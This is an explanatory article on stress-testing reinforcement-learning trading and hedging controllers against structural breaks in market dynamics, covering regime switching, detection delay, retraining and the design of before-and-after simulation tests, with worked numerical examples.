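# Testing learned trading controllers on structural breaks: regime, correlation and volatility-of-volatility scenarios

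## Learned trading controllers, market regimes and structural breaks

A learned trading controller ("controller" for short) is a trained policy, usually a neural network, that maps market observations and current holdings to trades, quotes or hedge positions. Its builder trains it on simulated markets, historical prices or both, then runs it on a live market that may not resemble either. A structural break is a change in the rules or parameters that generate the market data. Testing a controller on a break means running it on a market whose rules or parameters change at some date.

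A test needs a narrower definition of "break" than the everyday one, which can cover anything alarming in a price chart. A large loss can also come from bad luck when the market's statistical behavior hasn't changed, or from the market's usual moves between calm and stress.

### Observations, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025) describes the main financial uses in terms of the controller's observations, possible actions and rewards.

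In portfolio allocation, the controller observes its current weights, recent returns and perhaps some economic indicators, then picks target weights for the next period. The reward is typically a risk-adjusted return after trading costs. One surveyed design takes the high, low and closing prices of a set of stocks over the last 50 days and outputs weights without a forecasting step.

A market maker posts a price at which it will buy and a higher one at which it will sell, and earns the difference, or spread. A market-making controller observes its inventory, the order book and volatility, then sets the two quotes and the order sizes. Its reward is the spread it captures minus penalties for holding a large one-sided position and for trading with traders who have better information about where the price is going.

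Option hedging differs in that the controller is often scored only at the end. A dealer who has sold an option owes a payoff that depends on the share price, and trades the shares to offset it. The controller observes prices and the time left, and decides how many shares to hold. Its loss is the payoff owed minus the gains from trading. Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, train hedging controllers on the whole distribution of these losses, weighting the worst outcome about 55 times as heavily as the best.

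*Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information* (Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo, 2026) gives a simple example of a step-by-step reward. Its controller trades a signal that tends to return to a certain level, such as the price gap between two related shares. Each period, the controller chooses a new holding, and its reward is that holding times the next change in the signal, minus a fixed cost per unit traded. If it raises its holding from 2 units to 5 at a cost of 0.05 a unit, and the signal then rises by 0.20, the reward is 5 × 0.20 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85.

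That problem is difficult because the signal returns to a hidden level that jumps. A signal at 1.0 is a buy if the level is 1.5 and a sell if the level is 0.5. The level is a latent parameter, meaning that it drives the market but the controller has to infer it from the past. Many controllers therefore use recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of earlier observations. Macrì and colleagues tried three ways of supplying the hidden information. Controllers given an explicit estimate of the probability of each level earned more than those given either the raw network memory or a forecast of the next signal value, both in simulation and on real pairs of shares.

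A controller can also learn to estimate current volatility without being explicitly trained to. Mueller and colleagues fitted small auxiliary networks to recover this estimate from the internal memory of their hedging controllers, and the networks' error in matching current volatility fell as training went on. They add that this does not prove that the hedge uses everything the memory contains. Still, it suggests that a break could do damage by leaving an outdated estimate in the memory.

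### Training and backtesting

Training in a simulator is a loop. In deep hedging, the method that Buehler and co-authors introduced in 2019, it runs like this:

1. Simulate a large number of price paths.
2. Run the current network on every path and record its positions.
3. Compute the final profit or loss on each path.
4. Adjust the network's weights in the direction that lowers a chosen measure of risk, and start again.

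A simulator can generate as much training data as the computing budget allows, and whoever runs it knows its true parameters and can change them, which matters a great deal for testing. However, the controller learns to perform well in the simulator's market, whether or not that market resembles a real one.

Training on historical data avoids an invented market, but the record is fixed, so the controller cannot try a different action and see what would have followed. This limitation matters more if the controller's own trades move the market. Mueller and colleagues assume they do not, which makes it possible to score any position on a historical price path by simple multiplication. That assumption is acceptable for a small hedger but fails for a market maker, because a different quote would have attracted different trades. Halperin and colleagues therefore treat a realistic simulator of order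 flow as crucial for market making.

A backtest runs a trained controller over past data and adds up what it would have made or lost. A fair backtest uses dates that played no part in training. Mueller and colleagues used the stocks that made up the S&P 100 index at the end of 2015. They fitted their simulator's range of volatilities to prices from 2006 to 2015 and trained the controllers entirely in simulation. They then backtested the controllers on the same stocks from 2016 to 2025, counting each overlapping window of 128 trading days as one hedging problem. Neighbouring windows for a stock share 127 of their 128 days, so the windows provide much less independent evidence than the same number of non-overlapping windows would.

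A backtest contains only the structural breaks that happened during the years it covers, and nobody can say exactly when the parameters changed or what their new values were. A simulated break run is one evaluation episode in which a specified break occurs, so the date and size of the break are known.

### Drawdown and expected shortfall

Profit alone is a poor measure of how a controller handles adverse markets, so tests usually also report at least drawdown and expected shortfall. Drawdown is the fall in account value from its previous peak. Expected shortfall, which many papers call conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss in a stated share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

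Maximum drawdown measures the largest fall from a peak within a single run, while expected shortfall averages the worst final losses across many runs, so a controller can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a controller goes through 100 runs, each starting with 100 in the account. In one run the account climbs to 120, falls to 90 and finishes at 105. The run made money, but its maximum drawdown was 30 out of 120, or 25%, enough for many investors to have pulled out before the recovery. If the five worst runs lost 10, 12, 15, 20 and 43, the expected shortfall at the 5% level is their average, 20. The run with the 25% drawdown doesn't enter that average because it ended with a gain.

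### Bad draws, regime switches and breaks

Write Y_t for what the market shows on day t, such as a return, and x_t for the latent parameters in force that day. A simulator then draws each observation from

p(Y_t | Y_{t-1}, x_t),

the probability distribution of today's observation given yesterday's observation and the current parameters. Mueller and colleagues start from this form with x fixed and then let it vary.

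In the simplest useful example, daily returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and their standard deviation, x_t, is 1% when the market is calm and 2% when it is under stress. One day the price falls by 4%. What could explain the fall?

A market's parameters may be unchanged after a large one-day fall. In the calm state, a fall of four standard deviations or more occurs about once in 31,600 trading days, or once in 126 years. If the fall was such an extreme draw, a controller that lost money on it was unlucky.

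More plausibly the market had moved into stress, where such a fall comes about one day in 44. A spell during which the market follows one set of dynamics is a regime, and the standard model of movement between regimes is the Markov-switching model that the economist James Hamilton published in 1989. In it an unobserved state picks which parameters apply, and the chance of each state tomorrow depends only on the state today. Song and Woźniak (2020), in *Markov Switching*, give the name transition matrix to the grid of these chances. For the example it might be:

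| | Calm tomorrow | Stressed tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Calm today | 99% | 1% |
| Stressed today | 4% | 96% |

In this example, calm spells last 100 days on average and stressed spells last 25. The market is therefore in stress on 25/(100 + 25), or 20%, of days in the long run, by the formula in Hamilton's *Regime-Switching Models* (2005).

This market is stationary even though it switches between calm and stressed regimes. Dynamics are stationary when their statistical properties do not depend on the date, so a month starting in 2030 has the same distribution of possible returns as a month starting in 2040. A regime-switching market is stationary if its switching probabilities are fixed, its behaviour within each regime is stationary, and the first day's regime is drawn from the long-run shares (here 80% calm and 20% stressed). If every simulated path starts in calm, the early days will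 be quieter than the later ones, and the simulated returns will not be stationary. The definition applies to returns, and prices can wander without limit even when returns are stationary.

A jump in a parameter is therefore not a sign of a structural break. Mueller and colleagues build a stationary simulator in which volatility has a 1% chance each day of being redrawn from a fixed distribution, so roughly half of the paths over a 64-day hedge contain at least one redraw. Skewness, frequent extreme values and volatility clustering do not establish a break either. Timmermann (1999), in *Moments of Markov Switching Models*, derives how much of each can arise from fixed switching probabilities alone.

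A controller's performance can drop sharply even when the market's rules have not changed. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint by an independent researcher, expresses the gap between training and deployment losses as the difference in the share of stressed days multiplied by the extra loss on a stressed day. If 20% of days in the training data were stressed, 40% are stressed the next year, and the loss on a stressed day is 5 higher than on a calm one, the average daily loss rises by 0.20 × 5 = 1. This is only approximate for a controller, because today's loss also depends on positions it took under yesterday's regime. On 25 years of global equity indices, Poudel found that a penalty based on the crisis share that occurred tracked the real gaps fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.73), while a version computed from training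 data alone showed no significant correlation. So a tester who sees a controller do badly in a stressful year should check the mix of regimes before attributing the result to a structural break.

The remaining explanation for the 4% fall is a structural break. Perhaps the daily chance of leaving the calm regime has risen from 1% to 5%, or the calm regime now has a standard deviation of 1.5%. The market may be stationary before and after such a change, but it is not stationary over a period that includes the change.

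On real data it is often impossible to tell a switch from a break. Under the matrix above, a stressed spell that has already run for 100 days has less than a 2% chance of lasting another 100. A spell that did last that long would be unusual, but it wouldn't prove a break. In a simulator, the tester knows whether there was a break because they set the new parameter value themselves.

The distinction matters because the controller's inference about the current regime depends on the switching probabilities it learned in training. If an ideal statistical estimate put the probability of calm at 100% yesterday, and the market has a 1% daily chance of entering stress, the 4% fall raises the probability of stress to 67%. In a second market, where that daily chance is 0.1%, the same fall raises it to only 17%. A controller trained on the second market and run on the first is therefore slow to react,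 and more training data from the second market would not have helped.

Hamilton objects to the idea of a structural break. Changing a model's parameters on a given date may repair a forecast, Hamilton argues, but it is unsatisfactory as a probability law because nobody would have foreseen the date with certainty. Hamilton prefers a larger model in which the shift was one of the things that could happen. In that model, a permanent shift is a regime with a 100% chance of persisting. By this reasoning, any break can be treated as a regime switch if the model is large enough.

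That seems right, if incomplete, and it makes "break" a relative term, meaning a change in something that a reference model holds fixed. This does little harm in testing, provided the tester writes down the reference model, which will usually be the training simulator or a model fitted to the training history.

### The parameters that a test can break

Three types of structural break recur here, and each changes a different part of the model. A regime-transition shift changes the transition matrix. If the daily chance of leaving stress falls from 4% to 1%, the average stressed spell grows from 25 days to 100, though individual calm and stressed days look the same as before.

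A correlation break changes the correlation matrix, the grid of numbers that measure how strongly each pair of shocks moves together. The shocks may be to two assets, or to an asset's price and its own volatility. Each series can still look normal by itself.

The last family changes the volatility of volatility, or how strongly volatility itself fluctuates. In the Heston model, a standard description of a share whose variance V moves randomly, the variance follows

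dV_t = κ(v̄ − V_t) dt + ξ √V_t dB_t.

The first term pulls V back towards its long-run level v̄ at speed κ. The second adds random shocks dB_t, and ξ, the volatility-of-volatility parameter, sets their size. Raising ξ makes variance swing more widely around the same long-run average. Mueller and colleagues use this model to shift the correlation between price and variance, but they treat ξ as known, so their experiment does not test a break in ξ.

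### What "unseen in training" can mean

A structural break may or may not be new to the controller, and the claim that a scenario was "unseen in training" can mean several things, some much stronger than others.

The simplest case is a parameter value not seen in training, such as a volatility of 60% a year when training covered 10% to 40%. But the volatility distribution that Mueller and colleagues fitted to their stocks gives some probability to every positive value, so strictly speaking no volatility is unseen. The tester therefore has to choose a cutoff, for example by treating a value as unseen if it falls outside the range that holds 99% of training draws.

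The combination of values may instead be new, even though each value is familiar. Bekaert notes in a co-written paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research that international equity returns are more highly correlated in bear markets than in normal times. A two-regime simulator fitted to that pattern would produce calm markets with low correlation and falling markets with high correlation, but never a calm market with high correlation. Checking each parameter's range separately would not reveal this gap.

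The third possibility is an unseen mechanism, where the way the market changes is itself new. Mueller and colleagues, for example, trained two controllers on volatilities from the same distribution. For the first, the simulator drew a volatility at the start of each path and kept it fixed, while for the second it could redraw volatility on any day. They tested both on paths where volatility shifts once, when hedging begins. Both controllers had trained on the values before and after the shift, but only the second had trained on paths where volatility changed, so the mechanism was unseen only for the first.

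## Why assuming unchanging dynamics becomes unsafe over a long horizon

A controller can trade profitably for years before its market's dynamics change. The longer it runs, the more likely it is to encounter a break and the worse it may handle one, because years of earlier data can lead it to assign little uncertainty to the estimates it uses to size positions. It may also take months to detect the change.

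### Exposure to breaks accumulates

Suppose that a break has the same probability p on every trading day, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one break in n days is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the probability of a break on any trading day is p = 0.0002, breaks come on average once in 5,000 trading days, or about once in 20 years. The chance of at least one break is about 5% over 250 trading days (one year) and 39% over 2,500 (ten years). A firm that runs the same controller in ten markets with independent breaks has the same 39% chance of at least one break in one year.

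A larger share of a long run also comes after a break. On average, about 2.5% of the days in a one-year run follow a break, compared with about 21% in a ten-year run. Ten one-year tests that each start from the training parameters cover as many days as one ten-year test, but only about a ninth as many days after a break.

Nobody knows p, and a record without breaks is weak evidence that it is low. If p were 0.0012, six times higher, ten years would still pass without a break 5% of the time, and the chance of a break in the coming year would be 26%.

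Researchers have found breaks in models that forecast stock returns. *Break Risk*, a study of this instability, cites Pástor and Stambaugh, who in 2001 identified multiple breaks in a model linking the equity risk premium (the extra return on shares over safe assets) to changes in market volatility. It also cites four later studies that found an unstable relation between returns and the dividend-price ratio. A richer model might account for some of these breaks, but a controller trained on the simpler model would still encounter them.

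A training history also contains less information about regimes than its length suggests. Poudel derives an upper bound on the future error rate of a classifier in a market that switches between calm and crisis. Besides the penalty for a changed mix of regimes, the bound contains a term for limited data. That term depends on the number of roughly independent blocks in the history, because one crisis day usually follows another. Each block has a length of about

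ln(n/m) / g,

where n is the number of days, m is the long-run share of the rarer regime and g is the sum of the two daily switching probabilities. Take the earlier example of a market that enters stress with probability 1% and leaves it with probability 4%, so that g = 0.05 and m = 20%. Ten years of daily data then amount to 13 blocks. With so few, Poudel's formula guarantees the measured share of stressed days only to within 41 percentage points at 95% confidence. That guarantee is very loose, since the actual standard error in this example is about 5 points, but even 5 points is a lot when the true share is 20%.

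Poudel also proves that training on more calm data cannot eliminate a certain extra error. If two markets behave identically in calm and differently in crisis, a learner trained only on calm days cannot tell which market it is in, so it must do badly in at least one of them. The extra error is proportional to the daily chance of entering the crisis multiplied by how distinguishable the two regimes are to that class of model. The result covers classification errors, not trading losses, and assumes fixed switching probabilities. The reasoning still applies to a structural break, because no training day came from the new dynamics.

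Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2011), in *Predictability of stock returns and asset allocation under structural breaks*, allowed the parameters of a return forecast to break both in the historical data and after the investor has bought. They found multiple breaks in forecasts based on the dividend yield or a short-term interest rate. They concluded that model instability is a very important source of risk for buy-and-hold investors with long horizons, and that it can make the best allocation to stocks shrink as the horizon lengthens.

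A rough calculation shows where that slope comes from. Let stock volatility be 15% a year, and let breaks arrive at the rate above, which is h = 0.05 a year. Each break permanently moves the expected annual return up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of s = 10 percentage points. A break in year u affects all the T − u years that remain, so breaks add about

h s² T³ / 3

to the variance of the T-year return, while ordinary fluctuations add 0.15² × T. At one year, breaks raise the variance by less than 1%, and at ten years by 74%. An investor who holds stocks in proportion to expected return divided by variance would hold 43% less at ten years than in a market without breaks.

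A controller that trades every day is better off than a buy-and-hold investor because it can cut its position after a break. To do so, it has to revise its estimates, which some common training methods make harder each day.

### Confidence grows

Many simulators draw a hidden parameter once at the start of each path and keep it fixed. Builders do this to make a controller robust to a parameter they can't estimate precisely. This works at the start of a path, because the controller has to choose positions that suit many possible values.

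However, every later observation on that path comes from the same value. If different parameter values produce different distributions of observations, then by Doob's theorem the correct belief about the parameter narrows to the true value with probability one, and its variance falls to zero. Mueller and colleagues call this vanishing ambiguity. In training, the controller learns to rely more on its estimate the longer it has observed a market, so it specialises.

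Their investment example shows what happens if the parameter then changes. One asset has a volatility of 15% a year, and its expected return is hidden. The controller picks a position each day for 2,520 trading days, or ten years of 252 days. Its score adds up the expected value of 1 − exp(−λ × profit) for each day, with λ = 200, which penalises a loss more than it rewards an equal gain. The best position on any day is then

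estimated expected return / (λ × forecast variance of the return).

In the static simulator, the expected return comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 10% a year and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and it stays fixed. After n days of returns, the variance of the controller's belief is

τ²σ² / (σ² + nτ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the initial belief and σ is the volatility of returns, both in daily units. For these settings, the uncertainty falls from 20 points to 6.4 after five years and 4.6 after ten. The formula doesn't contain the returns themselves, so no surprise, however large, can make this controller less sure.

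In the second simulator, the expected return changes each day and is pulled back toward an average of 10%. Mueller and colleagues set the size of the daily changes so that the uncertainty stays at 20 points indefinitely.

They then ran both controllers on a market whose expected return is 36% a year for five years and −16% for the next five. These values are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the static distribution, so the static controller had trained on values at least as extreme. For comparison they included an oracle benchmark, a policy that always knows the true expected return. Their formulas give the following average estimates:

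| Estimated expected return, per year | Oracle | Static training | Changing-parameter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the switch | 36% | 33% | 22% |
| 160 trading days after | −16% | 28% | 0% |
| Five years after | −16% | 10% | −2% |

After five years of a falling market, the static controller's average estimate is still a gain of 10% a year, so it still holds the asset. It weights all ten years equally, and the gains from the first five outweigh the losses from the last five. The average estimate would turn negative only after nearly twelve years of the falling market.

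The other controller discounts old returns. By 160 days after the switch it had, on average, sold its holding. This protected it from the fall, but it gained little from shorting. Its return estimate settled at −2%, which justified only a small short position because the expected return in training always drifted back toward 10%. Discounting had left it worse off just before the switch, when it held 62% of the oracle's position, against 93% for the static controller, and had accumulated less utility. Over the full ten years, however, it came out well ahead of the static controller.

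The example shows a mechanism and does not measure any real market. Its switch is very large, trading is free, and the static controller would have done better if the expected return had never changed. But Mueller and colleagues found the same pattern in neural hedging controllers, for which no such formulas exist.

Most real learners fall between these two. Qiu (2026), in *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks*, models investors who accept that expected returns drift but underestimate how much, and who ignore the possibility of jumps. They correct their estimate by a fraction K of each surprise. The less drift they assume, the smaller K is, and Qiu proves that their estimates then stay biased for longer after a jump. In the simplest version, with no pull toward an average, half the error remains after 69 observations if K is 1%, and after 693 if K is 0.1%.

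Training against a worst case doesn't necessarily help. In the same investment problem, a controller that maximises its score under the least favourable fixed expected return never invests if the permitted range includes zero. A less conservative version minimises its largest shortfall against the oracle. Mueller and colleagues prove that this version also specialises, in that the fraction of days on which its position differs noticeably from the oracle's goes to zero as the horizon grows. It failed to adapt to the same switch because its worst cases included only markets that never change.

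### Keeping the controller unsure

Mueller and colleagues propose training in simulators with stationary ambiguity. Let π_t be the correct probability distribution for the current hidden parameter, given everything the controller has observed up to day t. Ambiguity is stationary if the process π_t is stationary. The controller may be less sure in a turbulent month than in a quiet one, but it is not systematically surer on day 1,000 than on day 10.

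A simple way to let the dynamics change is to give each day a small probability α of a redraw, or refresh, as the volatility simulator does. Setting α to zero makes the simulator static. With α = 1%, the chance of no refresh is 37% in the last 100 days and 8% in the last 250 days, about one trading year. The controller therefore learns that year-old observations are usually irrelevant.

Macrì and colleagues update beliefs about hidden regimes in two steps. They multiply yesterday's probabilities by the transition matrix, then reweight each regime by how likely today's observation is under it. In the earlier example of a 4% fall, the first step gave stress a 1% probability, and the second raised it to 67%. If we assume regimes never change, the first step leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a regime with zero probability stays at zero however far the price falls.

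A stationary simulator is not necessarily a good one. If the parameter never changes and the controller has an infinite history of observations, ambiguity is stationary only because it is always zero. The starting state of each path also matters. Many builders, for example, start the Heston model at the same variance on every path. A controller that cannot observe variance then has its exact value on the first day and a less certain estimate afterwards, so it starts out overconfident. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by drawing the starting state from its long-run distribution and letting the controller observe a stretch of prices before it can trade.

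They offer no general rule for choosing α. It has to be small enough that the simulated market still resembles the original between refreshes, and large enough that refreshes occur often in training. Their value of 1% produces a refresh every 100 days on average, 50 times as often as the breaks in the example above. A builder who expects one break in 20 years may find that training with such frequent refreshes sacrifices too much performance between breaks.

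The refresh scheme prepares a controller only for changes inside the simulator's range. Mueller and colleagues capped volatility at 100% a year when training for their backtest on real stocks, so even the controller trained with refreshes never trained on a higher value. A parameter that the simulator holds fixed is a bigger gap, because training under stationary ambiguity about one parameter is no evidence of robustness to a break in another. In the investment example, both controllers assume 15% volatility. If volatility doubled to 30%, the variance of returns would quadruple, and the better-adapted controller would hold about four times as much of the asset as it should for any given estimate of its expected return. It would also overreact to each day's return, because it would treat the extra noise as information about the average.

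### Positions rest on stale estimates

The cost of a slow estimate is easiest to see in a volatility target, a common rule for sizing positions. The controller wants its book (all of its positions together) to have a volatility of 10% a year, so it sets

exposure = 10% / estimated volatility.

Suppose it estimates variance as a weighted average of past squared returns in which the weights halve every 60 trading days. True volatility has been 10% for a long time, and exposure is therefore 1, meaning that the book is as large as the account. Then true volatility jumps to 30%. After n days, the average variance estimate is

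0.30² − (0.30² − 0.10²) × 2^(−n/60).

On the first day, the volatility estimate hasn't changed, so the book runs at 30% volatility, three times the target. After 20 days, the estimate is about 16%, exposure is 0.61 and the book runs at 18%. After 60 days, it still runs at 13%. The standard deviation of the book's return over those 60 days is about 9%, compared with 4.9% if the book had stayed at its target volatility.

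The losses compound because exposure is highest at the beginning and falls as the variance estimate catches up. Suppose the market falls by 0.5% a day for the first 20 days after the jump, then climbs back to its starting level over the next 20. Ignoring daily noise and assuming the variance estimate follows its average path, the stale book loses 7.4% on the way down, compared with 3.3% for a book that has the correct exposure of one third throughout. On the way up, the stale book's exposure has dropped to between 0.61 and 0.51, so it gains only 5.7%, on a smaller account. It finishes 2.1% below where it began, although the market has fully recovered and the correctly sized book has broken even. If several such episodes follow one another, each loss applies to an account already reduced by the previous ones.

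A shorter memory reduces the damage. One benchmark in Mueller and colleagues' backtest multiplies the old variance estimate by 0.94 each day, which gives a half-life of about 11 days. That estimator would bring the book down to 12% volatility after 20 days. But in a stable market its volatility estimate has a typical error of about 12%, compared with 5% for the 60-day version, so it trades more often on noise. Another of their benchmarks weights all past returns equally. After ten calm years, it would still leave the book at 27% volatility 60 days into the new market.

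A learned controller's memory length comes from training, not from an explicit half-life. If its training data contained no volatility jumps, nothing in training favoured a short memory.

### Detection takes time

How quickly could anyone know that a break has occurred? The standard detector compares how likely each day's return is under the old rules and under the new ones. It adds up the logarithm of that ratio day by day, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms and a longer delay. The statistician Gary Lorden gave a first-order approximation for the trade-off:

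delay ≈ ln(mean time to a false alarm) / KL divergence.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of the log ratio on a day after the break, so it measures how much evidence for the new rules a typical day provides. If one false alarm is allowed per 2,500 trading days, the delay is roughly the logarithm of 2,500, which is 7.8, divided by the divergence. For normally distributed returns with a mean of zero, the jump in volatility from 10% to 30% has a divergence of 2.9, so the delay is about 3 days. A fall in the mean daily return of 0.2 standard deviations has a divergence of only 0.2²/2 = 0.02, so the delay is about 390 days.

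That second figure is too long. Lorden's formula becomes accurate as false alarms become extremely rare, and for a small shift in the mean, one in ten years is not rare enough. A better approximation for this case, due to David Siegmund, takes two steps. Write B for the mean time to a false alarm and D for the divergence, and find the positive y for which e^y − y − 1 = B × D. The delay is then

(e^(−y) + y − 1) / D.

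With B = 2,500 and D = 0.02, this gives a delay of about 150 days. A user who accepts one false alarm a year instead of one every ten years can cut the delay to about 60 days.

Even a 150-day detection delay is expensive. In a book with 10% volatility, a fall of 0.2 daily standard deviations in the mean costs about 0.13% of the account a day, or 19% over 150 days before compounding. The 150-day estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that the detector is given the exact new mean in advance. In the investment example, the mean falls by a similar amount, 0.22 standard deviations, and by Siegmund's formula an ideal detector would need about 135 days to find the change. The changing-parameter controller takes 160 days to sell its holding, which is close to the best possible with those returns.

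Smaller falls in the mean are harder to detect. A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return above the safe rate divided by its volatility, usually per year. If the ratio drops from 1 to 0, the strategy no longer beats the safe rate on average, yet its daily mean return has fallen by only 0.06 standard deviations. A detector set to give one false alarm in ten years has an expected delay of about 600 trading days, or more than two years, in detecting this fall.

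### Retraining and online adaptation

Retraining the controller every month, or letting it keep learning as it trades, largely avoids these problems when volatility jumps. The evidence arrives within days, and a controller that takes 60 days to respond is slow by design. But frequent retraining does not help much if the training window is long. Sixty days after the jump, a two-year window of 500 days is still 88% old data. A controller retrained that morning on equally weighted returns would estimate volatility at 14% when it is 30%, and its book would run at 21% volatility, which is worse than the simple average with a 60-day half-life.

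Retraining does not solve the problem when expected return falls, because the returns do not yet contain enough information to reveal the change. Sixty days of data cannot reliably distinguish a fall of 0.2 standard deviations from bad luck. Shortening the training window enough for the controller to react quickly would make it respond to noise in ordinary times.

Even a prompt alarm does not determine how the controller should respond. Qiu measures how poorly a stable model performs using the same log ratio that the detector sums, which compares a model that allows for breaks with one that doesn't. For a small set of standard factors (portfolios built to capture common sources of return), high scores were associated with stronger returns over long horizons. Across a wider collection of trading anomalies, high scores were more strongly associated with later drawdowns. Cutting all positions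 at every alarm would have given up some of the returns on the standard factors.

Mueller and colleagues consider the most thorough form of retraining. On every hedging date, a firm would fit a new parameter distribution to recent returns, train a new controller for the remaining period, and use only that controller's first trade. They expect this to track the current regime better than a single static controller. They did not backtest it because it would require a separate controller for every stock and date.

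They also point out that retraining solves only part of the problem, because each new controller still chooses its trade as if the parameter will never change again. This matters most for a controller that can trade options. In a calm market, one trained on fixed parameters may sell volatility, collecting premiums from buyers who want protection against large moves. A controller trained on parameters that change is less likely to make that trade, because calm periods ended during its training. If volatility then jumps overnight, the first controller already holds the losing position, and retraining it the next morning is too late to prevent the loss.

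## Setting up and scoring a before-and-after test

A before-and-after test measures how much running in one market worsens a controller's performance in the next. The tester runs the controller in a simulated market, changes one parameter partway through, and scores what it does afterwards. The tester then compares this score with scores from runs without a change, to separate the effect of the break from the ordinary difficulty of the new market.

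A simpler test leaves out the market before the break. Zhao and Cai (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Deep Hedging via Linearized Objective Neural Network*, trained neural hedgers on simulated prices with a volatility of 10% a year, then tested them on new prices at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Their own network's profits and losses stayed closer to zero than those of three alternatives at every level. But each test market had the same volatility from the first day, so no hedger went through a change from calm to volatile prices during a test. The network also received volatility as an input, so it didn't have to infer the new level from prices. The result is useful evidence about unfamiliar markets, but it doesn't show how well the network would cope with a change.

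### The steps in order

1. Fix the controller version. Save its weights, the constants that scale its inputs, its position limits and any rule by which it updates itself. Start every run from this saved copy, with its memory empty.
2. Run the controller through a warm-up period under the old parameters, so that it can form its estimates.
3. On a set date, change one parameter and nothing else. The price carries on from where it was, and the controller keeps its memory and gets no announcement.
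4. Continue under the new parameters, recording every position, trade and account value.
5. Repeat for every pair of values on a grid of old and new parameters. Pairs with equal values contain no break and serve as controls.
6. Run every competing controller on the same random seeds.

Even when only one parameter changes, the market's starting state can also affect the results. If the tester raises the long-run level of a slow-moving variance, the variance on the break date still depends on the old level, which makes the first weeks easier or harder for any controller. Mueller and colleagues avoid this in their test of price-variance correlation by drawing the starting variance from a distribution that the correlation does not affect. If that isn't possible, the tester should at least start the benchmarks from the same market state as the controller.

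A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers behind a simulated path. With no drift and volatility σ, the simplest simulator makes each day's log return

−σ²/500 + σZ/√250,

where Z is a standard normal shock and a year has 250 trading days. The tester can reuse the same shocks Z for every controller and every volatility. Competing controllers then get the same lucky and unlucky days, and much of the luck cancels when the tester subtracts one loss from the other. If each controller's loss has a standard deviation of 5 across runs and the two losses have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 7.1 on separate seeds. The same precision therefore takes a tenth as many runs. The market shocks need their own random-number stream. Otherwise a controller that draws one extra random number for its own use will change every later price.

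The same method works for a break run and its control. Wang and Buet-Golfouse (2026), in *Climate-Dyna Deep Hedging for XVAs*, study the extra cost that climate policy could impose on a bank's derivatives desk. They simulate each step twice from the same state and with the same shocks, once with climate effects and once without. A tester can likewise pair each break run with a no-break run that uses the same shocks. The difference in loss is the effect of the break on that path. To estimate error bars for these differences, the tester should resample whole pairs.

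Shared seeds don't remove the randomness in training. Two networks with different initial weights can behave differently even if their training was otherwise identical. Mueller and colleagues trained one network per simulator for each of their hedging problems, so their results don't show how much the gap would vary between training runs. A firm testing one particular network doesn't need to know this, but a claim about a training method requires training several networks.

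### Warm-up, break date and the position held

The warm-up must be long enough for the controller's estimate of the old parameter to settle. For volatility, 64 daily returns give an estimate with a standard error of about 9% of its value, but estimating an expected return takes years of data. A short warm-up makes a controller that grows overconfident in its estimate look more robust than it is, because the break comes before the overconfidence develops. Mueller and colleagues tried warm-ups from 4 to 128 days and recorded the worst loss on the volatility grid for each. Controllers trained on fixed volatilities became less robust as the warm-up grew.

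They trained new controllers for each length, which avoids warm-ups longer than any path in training. Such a warm-up may by itself make the controller behave oddly. Control runs of the same length will reveal this effect.

The break date should vary across training paths if the controller could otherwise learn it. The network in Mueller and colleagues' experiments receives the day number as an input, so if every training path had changed on day 65, the network could have learned to expect a change that day. Timing also affects how much damage a break does. A break late in an option's life leaves little time to correct the hedge, and near expiry the right hedge can change quickly with the price. It makes sense to run early, middle and late breaks and to compare results by the number of days since the break.

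An abrupt change is the harder test of peak risk, but a gradual one can keep a book over its risk limit for longer, so the choice depends partly on which failure the tester is looking for. The earlier volatility-targeting book, for example, aims for 10% volatility and estimates variance with a 60-day half-life. If true volatility jumps from 10% to 30%, the book's volatility starts at 30% and stays above 15% for 41 days. If variance instead rises in a straight line to the same final level over 60 days, the book's volatility peaks at about 18% but stays above 15% for 62 days. Both calculations assume that the estimate follows its average path.

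The tester must also choose what position the controller holds at the break. Mueller and colleagues let the controller observe prices but not trade during the warm-up, and changed volatility when trading began. The controller therefore held no position at the break, so the old volatility could affect its losses only through its memory, which was the effect they wanted to isolate.

A deployed controller usually holds a position, and a position in options can lose value immediately. A straddle pays the size of the share's move in either direction. One struck at today's price with 64 trading days left is worth about 4.0% of the share price at 10% volatility and 12.1% at 30%. If volatility jumped from 10% to 30%, a controller that had sold the straddle would lose about 8% of the share price as soon as the market repriced it, before making another decision. A second set of runs should therefore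 let each controller trade through the warm-up and carry its own position into the break. The controllers will then hold different positions, which makes it harder to tell a good reaction from a lucky position. A third set should start every controller from the same assigned position to separate the two.

### A worked case: hedging a straddle through a volatility break

In Mueller and colleagues' volatility experiment, the controller observes prices for 64 days, then spends 64 trading days using shares to hedge a straddle it has sold, with no trading costs. Volatility has one value during the observation period and another during the hedge, and the test repeats this over a grid of values.

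The test compares a controller trained in the static simulator with one trained in the refresh simulator, which redraws volatility with 1% probability each day. Both controllers are networks trained on 128-day paths. Each path contains two consecutive 64-day hedges, and the share price is reset to 1 at the start of the second. The first hedge begins with no prior observations and the second with 64 days of them, so the same network can be tested with and without a warm-up.

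Their main score is the semi-deviation,

√E[max(L − E[L], 0)²],

where L is the hedging loss. It measures how far losses spread above their average. Subtracting the average makes sense here because the simulated share has no drift, so trading it neither gains nor loses money on average. Every controller therefore has the same average loss at a given volatility, equal to the average payoff of the straddle.

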